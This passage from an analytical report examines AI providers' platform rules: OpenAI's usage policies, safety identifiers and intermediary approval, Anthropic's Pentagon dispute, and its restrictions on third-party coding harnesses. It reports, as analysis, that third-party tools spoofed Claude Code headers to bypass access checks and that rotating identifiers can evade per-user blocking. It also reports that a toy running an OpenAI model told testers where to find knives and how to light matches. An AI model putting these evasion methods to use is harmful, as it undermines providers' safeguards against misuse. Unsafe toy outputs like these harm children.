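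This rule has a good safety reason, since bad legal or medical advice can do serious harm. It also affects competition, because the policy binds OpenAI's customers and a start-up may have to pay a lawyer to help answer questions that ChatGPT answers without one. OpenAI could remove much of ChatGPT's advantage by publishing the standard it applies to ChatGPT and letting builders comply by using the same safeguards.

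OpenAI also widened its rule on high-stakes uses. In 2025 the policy required human review of automated "decisions" in areas such as housing, employment, credit and insurance. It now covers "actions", including transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The new wording suits agents, which can submit a form or move money without anyone calling it a decision. The £34 kettle refund would probably be too small to require human review, but cancelling a family's health insurance would clearly require it.

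Classifiers can help enforce some of these rules, such as those against helping someone make a weapon, because the violation is often visible in the text of the request. They can't detect whether a person in a photograph consented to its use, or whether a loan officer read the file before the bank turned someone down. OpenAI relies mostly on customers' honesty for rules that depend on such facts, but the rules also give it grounds to act after a journalist, victim or competitor exposes a breach.

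### Telling users apart behind one key

Monitoring also has a practical problem. A builder normally uses its own API key for all its customers, so the provider sees one account where there may be thousands of people. If each of *N* users independently has a probability *q* of attempting serious misuse in a given month, the chance that at least one of them does is:

```
1 - (1 - q)^N
```

Suppose *q* is one in 10,000. A product with 100 users then has about a 1% chance of a serious incident in a month, and a product with 10,000 users has a 63% chance. With 100,000 users, an incident is almost certain, even if the company is just as careful and its users just as honest.

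A provider that cannot tell an application's users apart has to penalise all of them or none. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how this works for GPT-5. Classifiers sort requests by risk, and an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels receives errors and a warning email. If the risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

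A safety identifier lets OpenAI act against one user instead. The builder attaches a string to each request that stays the same for each end user:

```json
{"model": "gpt-6.1-terra",
 "input": "Summarise this contract ...",
 "safety_identifier": "b81f6c02e9"}
```

OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* tells builders to create a safety identifier by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles the text in a way that gives the same result every time but is hard to reverse. For visitors who haven't logged in, builders can send a session ID. OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them.

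Hashing gives users less privacy than it may seem to. A company that has a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for matches, unless the builder has mixed a secret value into the hash. Builders who want to keep their customers' identities from OpenAI should add a secret value before hashing or hash a random internal number instead.

Once OpenAI can tell users apart, it can start with milder measures, such as holding back an answer to a suspicious user while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident that the user broke the rules, it blocks that user's identifier from its models. OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

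OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out a somewhat gentler process for models with strong hacking abilities. If an organisation sends user identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off only the affected user, after human review and warnings. If it sends none, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. For customers with Zero Data Retention, OpenAI also checks individual requests, and an error can arrive partway through an answer.

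The stronger block is flawed because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier. If a classifier mistakes a chemistry teacher for someone planning a poisoning, the builder could restore the teacher's access by issuing a new identifier. But OpenAI asks builders to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, so correcting a mistake this way looks the same as evading a block.

The identifier also works only if the builder is honest. A builder who sent a new string with every request could make one attacker look like a thousand different users. OpenAI can still act against the whole organisation, but only after it notices the pattern. This weakness matters most for intermediaries, whose business is to connect large numbers of strangers to models.

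### The approval rule for intermediaries

Since 20 November, anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, has had to get OpenAI's review and approval first. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), OpenAI's examples are model routers and AI gateways. A router offers models from many companies through one account and one API key. A gateway is similar but often adds logs and spending limits.

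Using an OpenAI model in an application's features does not by itself require approval. The contract-summary company and the shop with the refund assistant are therefore exempt, but both must follow the rest of the policy. A company that runs a gateway only for its own staff is probably exempt too, because employees are not normally third parties.

Other products are harder to classify. A writing application might have its own editor but also a box where users can choose a model and send it any prompt. The editor is an ordinary feature, but the box gives users something close to direct access. The policy doesn't define how much processing an application must do before the access stops being direct. The company would almost certainly need approval if it gave users an API key that worked in other software.

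According to EconoTimes, approved intermediaries must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and act on what they find, and align enforcement across their services. For example, a router that learned a customer was using GPT-6 Sol to write malware would have to investigate, not just forward the requests and leave the matter to OpenAI. It would also need records detailed enough to identify the customer.

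EconoTimes' wording suggests that the last duty requires an intermediary to treat a user consistently across the services it runs, but Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes it as a ban that follows users from one site to another.

Huxiu's version would be much harder to carry out. Each site creates its own safety identifiers, so the same person usually has a different string on each, unless the sites hash the same email address in the same way. A ban across sites would require the sites to share information about their customers. It would stop some attackers from moving to the next router, but a mistaken ban would also lock an innocent user out of the other sites.

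At least one gateway already had some of the necessary features. *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, part of the documentation for the web-hosting company Vercel's gateway, explains how to send providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta a separate identifier for each end user. Vercel last updated it in September 2026, before OpenAI announced the approval rule.

### Safety reasons and commercial ones

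Huxiu reports that OpenAI describes two layers of protection. The first is inside the model, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, and stays in place even when an intermediary passes on the request. The second surrounds the model, including monitoring, human review and investigations. An intermediary can weaken this second layer by hiding who sent a request. Someone OpenAI has banned could open an account with an intermediary that doesn't screen its customers carefully and reach the same model within minutes.

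A narrower rule might close much of this gap. OpenAI could require intermediaries to use safety identifiers and keep its power to cut off those that ignore abuse. The argument for requiring approval is that identifiers are easy to fake, and a check before access begins may reveal that a router keeps no usable records. That argument would be stronger if OpenAI published the standard applicants must meet.

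Huxiu thinks money is also an important motive. It says some unauthorised resellers get access through pools of stolen or shared accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price, which takes sales from OpenAI. Intermediaries also handle large volumes of model output, which is useful for training rival models. OpenAI bans this use, and approved intermediaries could help it enforce the ban.

The rule would affect intermediaries very differently. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun announced a router called b.ai in May 2026, and it had more than two million users by early July, according to Huxiu. It attracts users partly by offering blockchain logins and anonymous payment, which would make it harder to fulfill a duty to investigate misuse. Huxiu expects that b.ai will have to change substantially or give up OpenAI's models.

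OpenRouter is in a much better position. It offers more than 300 models, charges a 5.5% fee when customers add credit, and reportedly serves over five million developers. The payments company Stripe announced in August that it was buying OpenRouter, reportedly for about $7.5 billion. A company of that size can afford investigators and lawyers, so Huxiu suggests that the approval rule may protect established routers from new competitors.

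Huxiu, which says it is partly speculating, gives two reasons why OpenAI would license routers when it could try to shut them all down. Routers reach customers OpenAI doesn't serve well, and these customers would switch to another company's models if their router lost GPT. Approved routers would also take over some of the work of policing small, risky accounts.

The policy also matters to builders because it affects how easily they can switch models. Routers make multihoming easier, because a builder can often change models by editing one setting. OpenAI now has a say over which companies may offer its models this way. Nothing in the policy stops OpenAI from attaching commercial conditions to an approval, such as better placement for its models, although that doesn't mean it has done so. Refusing a router would hurt OpenAI too, since the router's customers could still easily switch to Claude,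 Gemini and the Chinese models.

### The first weeks of the rule

OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that the rule is in force and that existing agreements continue to apply, including any permissions they expressly grant. An intermediary whose contract already allows it to resell access may therefore be able to continue, but a small router that signed up under the standard terms has less protection.

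Neither the policy nor the update includes criteria for approval, a deadline for OpenAI's decisions or a list of approved intermediaries. According to Huxiu, OpenAI promised that enforcement would be consistent, proportionate and based on documented conduct and risk. It also said it would reconsider a restriction if the intermediary's behaviour, commitments or safeguards changed enough to resolve the original concern, but did not explain how this would work.

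Because there is no list, a company that reaches OpenAI's models through a router can't look up whether the router is approved, and it could lose access to those models without having broken any rule itself. The sensible precaution is to ask the router for written confirmation and keep a direct OpenAI account ready.

Anthropic also changed its rules that month. Its update, in force since 12 November, instead clarifies which people and businesses fall under Claude's regional restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

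### A rifle mount and a teddy bear

OpenAI's enforcement against ordinary builders is mostly invisible, but two cases became public because the products were so striking.

In January 2025, videos spread online showing an engineer known as STS 3D giving spoken orders to a motorised rifle mount. OpenAI's model turned his words into instructions, and the mount swung round and fired. OpenAI cut off his access. It told the news site Futurism that it had identified a violation of its policies and ordered him to stop before Futurism asked about it.

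OpenAI's policy clearly forbids using its services to develop weapons, and the company quickly banned the engineer once the videos were circulating. But the ban removed only the language model, which was the easiest part of the device to replace. The engineer still had the motors, the mount and the code that moved them. Turning a sentence such as "aim left" into a command doesn't require an advanced model, so an open-weight model on a home computer could do it, and no provider could block it.

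In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of AI toys in its annual *Trouble in Toyland* report. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and discussed sexual subjects in detail. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy stopped selling its toys while it carried out a safety review.

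The bear was back on sale before the end of the month. FoloToy said it had spent a week reviewing and strengthening its safeguards, and Futurism reported that the toy's settings now offered OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. This is weak evidence that OpenAI had restored the account, because a developer can also reach those models through an intermediary. Either way, the suspension was at most a short interruption. It may still have pushed FoloToy to fix the toy, which a permanent ban might not have done, since the company could have moved to a less careful provider.

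The bear also shows that OpenAI lost useful information about products when it stopped reviewing them. OpenAI's servers processed the bear's conversations, but a question about matches looks harmless if the system doesn't know a small child is asking. An application form in 2022 could have revealed that the product was a toy. A reviewer might have approved it anyway, but would at least have known to ask how it behaved in long conversations.

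Two famous cases can't establish how well enforcement works in general. Both products were easy to film or buy, so they were more likely to attract attention than something like a landlord's software for quietly rejecting tenants. OpenAI could make its enforcement easier to assess by publishing how many builders it suspends each year, under which rules, how it found them and how many it later readmits.

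### Warnings, reasons and appeals

A builder who breaks a rule by accident needs to know what went wrong. After repeated high-risk biology or chemistry requests, OpenAI gives the builder some warning through an email and a notice period, usually seven days. Builders can also have warnings and deactivation notices about individual users sent to their own support or investigation staff.

A builder who sends no safety identifiers can get less warning before a restriction for suspected hacking. OpenAI tells customers, on its page about these checks, to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends. A researcher with other work can tolerate a week without access, but a company whose product depends on the model might have nothing to sell during that time.

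OpenAI says on its help pages that its notices about extra safety checks come from automated systems, and that seeing one does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. It also expects its cybersecurity checks to flag some legitimate research. When real attacks are rare, mistakes are likely to make up a large share of flags, for the reasons given in the previous section, so the appeals process has to correct many of them.

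In its policy, OpenAI promises that customers can appeal and that it "will work to make things right", but it doesn't promise an explanation. In the developer forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, described receiving a warning while building ordinary business software. The user said they appealed with a full description of the project, but the reply did not identify the prompt that had caused the warning, the rule involved or what to avoid in future.

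The developer's work included login systems, data exports, backups and administrative tools. Attackers are interested in the same things, so a classifier could plausibly have flagged the work by mistake. Without an explanation, the developer could only guess which normal tasks were now risky. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have known something the post left out.

OpenAI has a reason to say little about why it flagged a request, because a detailed explanation would help an attacker rephrase the request. But giving the rule and the time of the request would reveal almost nothing about how the classifier works, and it would let an honest developer find the request in their logs and work out whether a customer, a stolen key or a badly worded prompt had caused it.

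End users are in a weaker position than builders. If OpenAI blocks the chemistry teacher's identifier, the notice goes to the company that runs the teacher's application. The teacher may see only an error message and has to persuade that company to raise the case with OpenAI. OpenAI writes the rules, decides whether someone has broken them and hears the appeal. Its usage policy mentions no outside body that could overrule it.

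### The Pentagon rejects Anthropic's conditions

Most customers who dislike a provider's rules can only accept them or leave, but the US Department of Defense could also act against the provider. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence systems.

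Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had made parallel designations under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one.

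The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A military that plans an operation around a model has good reason to worry that the supplier might change the model's behaviour in an update, teach it to refuse certain orders or withdraw it at a critical moment. Because Anthropic had already said there were things it did not want Claude to do, this concern would apply even if the company were loyal.

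The main safety argument for structured access, as Shevlane made it, is that a provider that keeps its model behind an interface can change its mind after release and stop a harmful use. The court treated much the same power as a danger to the customer. Almost every provider of a hosted model has that power, so if it alone made a supplier a supply-chain risk, OpenAI and Google would be risks too. The government's case is more convincing if it rests on both the power and a supplier's stated willingness to use it. But then a provider could reduce its legal risk by having no principles about military use, or by not stating the ones it has.

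The Pentagon could protect itself in less drastic ways. It could run a fixed copy of a model on its own isolated computers, test every update before installing it, and require long notice before a supplier withdraws. These measures would prevent a sudden shutdown, but they could not remove a refusal that the supplier had already trained into the model. The government could also buy from another supplier, so that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would have to accept the other's terms.

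Changing suppliers might not end the argument, because OpenAI's policy contains similar limits. The October 2025 version required OpenAI's review and approval for national security and intelligence uses, and the November 2026 version extended this to law enforcement. Approved customers must preserve human judgement over the use of force, and OpenAI's principles restrict the use of its tools for mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI can also grant particular partners written exceptions, so the public policy doesn't show exactly what it has agreed with any one customer.

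On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

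## Restricting which software may use a subscription: the Claude Code dispute

A provider can limit which programs customers use to access its models, even for work that its usage policies allow. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions in other developers' coding tools, and it then revised the terms several times before the end of the year.

### Two prices for one model

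Customers who use Claude with an API key pay by the token for all the text the model reads and writes. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly price and can use Claude until they reach a limit. The Max plan costs $100 a month, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, and the larger Ultra plan costs $200, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

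A paid Claude subscription includes Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, which runs on the customer's computer. Other developers' harnesses include OpenCode, an open-source coding tool, and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that can keep working unattended. Before January, users could sign in to such tools with a Claude subscription and pay nothing beyond the monthly price.

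A flat subscription price suits use by people better than use by software. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* explains that a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. Each request also repeats the conversation so far, so an agent that has read a lot of code may send 100,000 tokens to get a few hundred back.

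Anthropic charges less for text that it has recently processed and kept in a cache. For Claude Opus 5.5, the October 2026 rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* are $0.20 per million tokens for cached input, $5 for new input that goes into the cache and $20 for output. Suppose a typical step has 98,000 cached tokens, 2,000 new ones and 500 tokens of output:

```
cached input:  98,000 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 = $0.0196
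new input:      2,000 × $5.00 / 1,000,000 = $0.0100
output:           500 × $20.00 / 1,000,000 = $0.0100
one step                                  = $0.0396
```

At about four cents a step, the monthly bill depends almost entirely on who or what is pressing the button:

| User | Steps in a month | Price through the API | Price on the Ultra plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer, 200 steps a day for 22 days | 4,400 | $174 | $200 |
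| An agent, two steps a minute for eight hours a night | 28,800 | $1,140 | $200 |
| The same agent running all day and night | 86,400 | $3,421 | $200 |

These are list prices, so they show what a subscriber could save, not what Anthropic would lose. The weekly limit might stop the agent before the end of the month. Anthropic sets that limit at five times the Pro plan's for Max and ten times for Ultra, but its plan table doesn't give the limits in tokens.

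The cost of the step also depends on how well the harness is built. If the harness kept changing the beginning of the conversation, Anthropic couldn't reuse the cached text, so all 100,000 tokens would cost the ordinary $4 per million. The step would then cost 41 cents, about ten times as much.

### How a server recognises a program

When a subscriber signs in to Claude Code, the program receives an access token linked to the subscription. The sign-in system, OAuth, lets a program use an account without having the password. API customers send a key instead, so the server can determine whether to count a request against a plan or add it to a bill.

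The pass identifies the customer but not the program, so a server has to recognise the program by other signs. Programs usually name themselves in headers, which are short labels attached to a request, as web browsers do. An official client may also send standard instructions, make requests with recognisable timing and report usage data, known as telemetry. According to VentureBeat, OpenCode and similar tools sent headers that made their requests appear to come from Claude Code.

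Some developers reported that Anthropic's servers also checked the list of tool definitions in each request. Outsiders can see only which requests succeed, so they can only guess that such a check exists, but it is plausible because the definitions differ between harnesses. If the report is right, the function-calling format also worked as an access check.

None of these signs is conclusive, because the customer's computer sends them all and another program can imitate them. A legitimate user with an unusual setup can also look like an impostor. Anthropic could not rely on technical checks alone, and over the following months it also used contract terms and legal demands.

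### From a block to a separate bill

Anthropic first tried to control heavy use with limits that applied to everyone. In 2025 it emailed subscribers to say it would add weekly limits from 28 August. In the email, which users discussed on Hacker News under the title *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic blamed account sharing, resale and people who left Claude running around the clock.

On 9 January 2026, Anthropic blocked outside harnesses from using its subscriptions, without giving notice. Users of OpenCode, Cline, RooCode and other tools got an error saying that their credential was "only authorized for use with Claude Code", according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline by a developer who uses both Claude Code and OpenCode. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed the same day that the company had tightened its safeguards against "spoofing the Claude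 Code harness". He admitted that abuse filters had banned some accounts by mistake, and said Anthropic was reversing those bans.

Anthropic seems to have enforced the restriction for roughly six weeks before putting it in writing. According to the developer's timeline, the new consumer terms date from 17–20 February and restricted subscription logins to Claude Code and Claude.ai. *Anthropic bans third party auth*, a blog post by drgore, also places the ban about a month after the OpenCode block.

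According to the timeline, Anthropic sent OpenCode legal demands on 19 March. OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, removed the Claude subscription login and the code that imitated Claude Code. On the page where he published the change, 540 people gave it a thumbs-down and 18 a thumbs-up.

The timeline lists OpenClaw among the tools that stopped working in January, but some subscribers must still have been using it, because Anthropic announced another cut-off in April. In an email that subscribers posted on Hacker News (*Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*), the company said that plans would stop covering outside harnesses on 4 April, starting with OpenClaw. It explained that such tools "put an outsized strain on our systems".

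This time Anthropic charged extra for access instead of blocking it. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that subscribers could keep using Claude in OpenClaw if they paid through the API or bought "extra usage" on top of their plan. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs 10 to 50 times as high as before. Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit, claimable until 17 April, and discounts of up to 30% on usage bought in advance.

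### A credit announced, suspended and replaced

Anthropic offered subscribers a new monthly credit for outside tools on 13 May, according to the developer's timeline, or 14 May, according to Digital Applied (2026). The credit would be $20 on the Pro plan, $100 on the smaller Max plan and $200 on the larger one, now called Ultra. Anthropic would deduct usage from it at standard API prices, and unused credit would expire at the end of each month.

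Anthropic presented this as the return of outside tools, but the credit also covered work that the ordinary plan had previously included. According to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*, the credit applied to the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, and to `claude -p`, a command that runs Claude Code without a conversation. At the rates in the calculation above, $200 would run the agent for about 42 hours, so a heavy user would lose usage worth far more than the credit. Theo Browne, a developer of coding tools, estimated that the effective price of such work would rise 25-fold.

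The May plan fit Anthropic's cost argument better than the January block did, because it treated the company's own automated tools like everyone else's. But it still didn't cleanly separate human use from automated use. Zed, which makes a code editor, warned its users that running Claude Code inside the editor would also draw on the credit, so a programmer who typed every prompt by hand would have paid API prices just for working in Zed.

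Anthropic suspended the plan on 15 June, the day it was due to begin. The company wrote in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* that, for now, the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps "still draw from your subscription limits".

On 7 October, Anthropic added a note to the same page announcing that Max, Ultra and Team plans now include monthly API credits, worth $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra. The amounts are the same as in May, but these credits come on top of the plan's limits. Subscribers can spend them in any outside tool that accepts a Claude API key, according to 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026). They can't spend them in Claude Code or the Claude apps, according to Anthropic's billing page.

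### What Anthropic allows now

Anthropic's rules distinguish between a subscriber who chooses a tool and a company that builds one. Most of the rules are in the legal terms for Claude Code, and the rest are in *Log in to your Claude account* and Anthropic's notes on the Agent SDK.

| Action | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Using Claude Code or a Claude app with one's own plan | Allowed, within the plan's limits |
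| Running the Agent SDK or `claude -p` with one's own plan | Allowed for ordinary individual use, within the plan's limits |
| Using an outside tool with an API key | Allowed, at a price per token |
| Signing in to an outside tool with one's own plan | At Anthropic's discretion, and it may charge API prices |
| Running unmodified Claude Code inside a product | Allowed if the company accepts the commercial terms and each user signs in and pays separately |
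| Offering a Claude login in one's own application, or sending customers' requests through a subscription | Forbidden without Anthropic's agreement |
| Making a tool that misrepresents its identity to the server | Forbidden |

Only the fourth row is unclear. Under Anthropic's June notice, third-party apps draw on the plan's limits, but on its login page Anthropic reserves the right to charge for them separately. In July the blog Invidious Musings reported that Pi, an independent coding harness, accepted a Claude login but warned that Anthropic would bill each token as extra usage. The notice may cover only apps built on Anthropic's own toolkit. A subscriber who wants to be sure of the price can use an API key.

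Some users have found a safer way to use a subscription with a different interface. In *T3 Code* (2026), nurguteszeug describes wanting Claude and OpenAI's coding models in one window but thinking that they could lose their account by signing in to Pi with a Claude subscription. They chose T3 Code, a new interface for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so each company's models still run in its own harness.

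The rule for builders is stricter and has stayed in place through every revision. A start-up can't sell a coding tool that runs on its customers' $200 subscriptions, even if it manages the load carefully. It has to use the API, where the heaviest user in the table would cost it $3,421 a month, or install Claude Code exactly as Anthropic publishes it. Anthropic can enforce these rules without notice.

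### Strain on servers, missing data and lock-in

Shihipar's main reason for the January block was that outside harnesses caused bugs and unusual patterns of use that Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users often blamed the model when a tool failed. Anthropic collects telemetry from Claude Code, so its engineers can investigate faults there much more easily. This is a good reason not to offer support for other harnesses but a weaker reason to block them, since Anthropic could have labelled them unsupported and asked their makers to identify themselves honestly.

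By April, Anthropic was emphasising the load on its systems. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Users Will Need to Pay More for OpenClaw*. Axios reported that the company was struggling to find enough computing power.

Critics could answer that Anthropic already had weekly limits, which cap a subscriber's use in any program. Claude Code can also be expensive. A Hacker News user whom VentureBeat quoted in January said a month of it could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices.

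But limits don't fully solve the problem, because a flat price depends on most customers staying well below them. Suppose 100 people each pay $200. If 90 of them use $100 worth of computing and 10 use $1,000 worth, the average cost is $190 and the provider makes a small profit. If automation turns another 10 into heavy users, the average rises to $280, even though nobody has exceeded a limit. Anthropic would then have to raise the price, lower everyone's limits or keep the heaviest kind of use out of the plan. This explanation fits Anthropic's terms, which say that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage".

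Critics also see the restriction as a form of lock-in. OpenCode users can change models without learning a new tool, so Anthropic has to win them again each time a competitor improves. Claude Code users get used to its commands and build their routines around it, which makes switching harder. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block a "paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code". Invidious Musings argued that the restriction also lets Claude Code fall behind other harnesses, because subscribers can't use their plans with them.

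Both explanations can be true. The cost problem is real, but the January block went further than solving it required. It excluded a person writing code by hand in OpenCode while leaving heavy automation available in Claude Code. The May credit would have matched the stated concern more closely, but Anthropic abandoned it.

The restriction does very little for safety. A customer could still use the same model in OpenCode by paying for an API key, and paying a flat price doesn't make a request more dangerous. Anthropic had a legitimate interest in stopping account sharing and resale, which hide who is using the model, but it could act against those without banning a tool that one person uses with one account.

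### OpenAI opens its subscriptions and Google closes accounts

Within days of the January block, Raad announced that he was working with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode. By about February, according to the developer's timeline, OpenAI had extended this to the tools OpenHands and RooCode. When Anthropic announced its credit in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two months of free Codex.

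Google, by contrast, restricted subscribers who had connected their Gemini plans to OpenClaw, without warning, on 12–14 February, according to the timeline. *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a post on Google's developer forum, complained that paying users had lost access and received automated rejections when they appealed. The evidence comes from users, so it doesn't show how many accounts Google restricted or why. Losing an account is a harsher penalty than an error message in one tool, and Anthropic mostly avoided imposing it except by mistake.

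OpenAI's openness may not last either. Its agents use far more computing than its human customers, and Axios expects every company to move away from unlimited plans eventually. A company trying to take customers from the market leader has more reason to absorb the cost of that computing than one that already has the customers. In late October, OpenAI doubled the allowances on several Codex plans. A day later, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified Ultra subscribers, which 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) interpreted as an attempt to win and keep users.

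### How much the threat of leaving achieved

Customer pressure may have forced Anthropic to back down in June, but no count exists of how many subscribers left. The suspension followed a month of angry replies and public promises to switch to Codex. George Hotz, a well-known programmer, had predicted in January that the block would send people to other providers and not back to Claude Code. Serving subscribers may also have become cheaper. Anthropic's price for output from its Opus models fell from $75 per million tokens for Opus 4.1 to $20 for Opus 5.5. Lower costs would make it easier for Anthropic to be generous in October even if nobody had complained.

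Anthropic withdrew a price rise and later added credits, but it kept its ban on products that run on their customers' subscriptions. The concessions went to individual subscribers, who could cancel at the end of the month and keep working in the same tool with another company's model. Companies that had built Claude into their own products were already paying API prices and got nothing from the June suspension.

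OpenCode permanently lost its Claude login, despite the support of hundreds of users. It survived because it could offer other models and still had API access to Claude, which Anthropic had largely cut off for the coding tool Windsurf in 2025. Being able to offer other models gave OpenCode little influence over Anthropic's rule.

The accusation of lock-in is therefore more serious than a complaint about one company's prices. Customers could threaten to leave partly because they used harnesses that worked with several providers. If subscription rules push most of them into their provider's own harness, leaving will become harder, and they may put up less resistance to the next price rise.

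Developers have found that they can use Anthropic's harness without its models. In July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, publicly explained how to run Claude Code with GPT-5.6 Sol and promised to reset his users' allowances if Anthropic blocked the method. A month later, a developer named Alex Getman did much the same and Anthropic banned his account, according to 冬梅 in *AI圈上演神级互撕！Codex、Claude Code两位负责人公开对喷* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show that the setup caused the ban. Cherny publicly replied by asking Sottiaux whether he would like a job at Anthropic. Sottiaux declined and reset the allowances anyway. In September, The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reported that developers were still using Claude Code with other companies' cheaper models to save money.

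## Retired interfaces, replaced models and providers that enter their customers' markets

A provider can end a type of product without writing a rule against it. Applications that still relied on OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface for making chat assistants, stopped working when the company shut it down on 26 August 2026, although OpenAI had never banned them. OpenAI didn't have to look for violations, and builders had no decision to appeal. A provider can also change a builder's business by replacing the model its product runs on, or by selling a competing product to the builder's customers.

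Retiring an interface, replacing a model or entering a customer's market can be an ordinary way of improving a product. It becomes a use of platform power when the provider relies on its customers' inability to leave, for example to impose a change they would otherwise refuse.

### From plugins to apps

OpenAI has repeatedly replaced its tools for outside developers. Some of these tools connect a company's service to ChatGPT, and others let a company build an assistant into its own product.

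| Product | Purpose | Launched | Closed | What builders had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins | Let ChatGPT use an outside service | March 2023 | April 2024 | Rebuild the plugin as a GPT |
| GPTs | Customised versions of ChatGPT, which can call outside services through "actions" | November 2023 | Still documented in May 2026 | Retest when OpenAI changes the model underneath |
| Assistants API, version 1 | Run an assistant inside the builder's product | November 2023 | December 2024 | Rewrite how the assistant uses tools |
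| Assistants API, version 2 | The same | April 2024 | August 2026 | Move to two newer APIs, Responses and Conversations |
| Apps SDK | Build applications that appear inside ChatGPT | October 2025 | Still open | Run an MCP server |

Suppose the courier company from the section on function calling wanted to let ChatGPT users book deliveries. In 2023 it would have published a description of its API and submitted it as a plugin. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones three weeks later. The courier could reuse most of its description as an action in a GPT, but users who had combined several plugins in one chat now had to find and open the courier's GPT. To build an app today, the courier needs an MCP server, and it can add its own buttons and maps. It could keep the same delivery system throughout and rewrite only a modest amount, but it had to attract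 users first to a plugin, then to a GPT and then to an app.

Terms can change within one product as well. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, charging merchants a small fee on each purchase. OpenAI's current guidance recommends that apps send buyers to an outside checkout, and it limits payment inside ChatGPT to selected partners and tests.

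The Assistants API took more work to leave. An assistant was a stored set of instructions with a model and tools. OpenAI kept each conversation on its servers as a "thread", and the builder's code started a "run" to have the assistant work on a thread. According to *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026), threads became conversations, runs became responses, and assistants became prompts, which builders could create only on OpenAI's website. A company whose software created an assistant for each customer therefore had to redesign that part.

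OpenAI had a reasonable case for the change. *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025) describes assistants as an early design from before reasoning models, and the new interface, the Responses API, can carry out several steps in a single call. Builders also had plenty of warning. When OpenAI released the Responses API in March 2025, it planned to close the old interface in the first half of 2026, as users noted in the forum thread *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?*. The formal notice in August 2025 allowed another year. But OpenAI told customers in an email, which one of them posted under the title *Deprecation Notice*, that it would not add features or support for new models during that time, so builders who needed a newer model had to move sooner.

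Some builders who followed OpenAI's advice had to move their assistants twice. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down reusable prompts on 30 November and told builders to keep the prompt text in their own code. A company that had turned its assistants into prompts just before the August deadline had about three months to move them again. OpenAI set the same closing date for Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents that it had launched only in October 2025. OpenAI gained little by making customers do the work twice, so this looks more like a change of plan than a use of power.

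Not every company made the move. OpenWidget's *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) told customers that the website chat tool would not support the new system and that they would lose access to their assistant's chat history. The Azure cloud version of the Assistants API was scheduled to close on the same day, according to company documentation quoted in an AI-generated answer on a help site run by Microsoft (2026). Microsoft directed those customers to its own agent service, so builders with identical code had to rewrite it differently depending on their provider.

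### Shorter lives for models

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Notice periods are much longer than in March 2023, when OpenAI gave users of its early Codex programming models three days.

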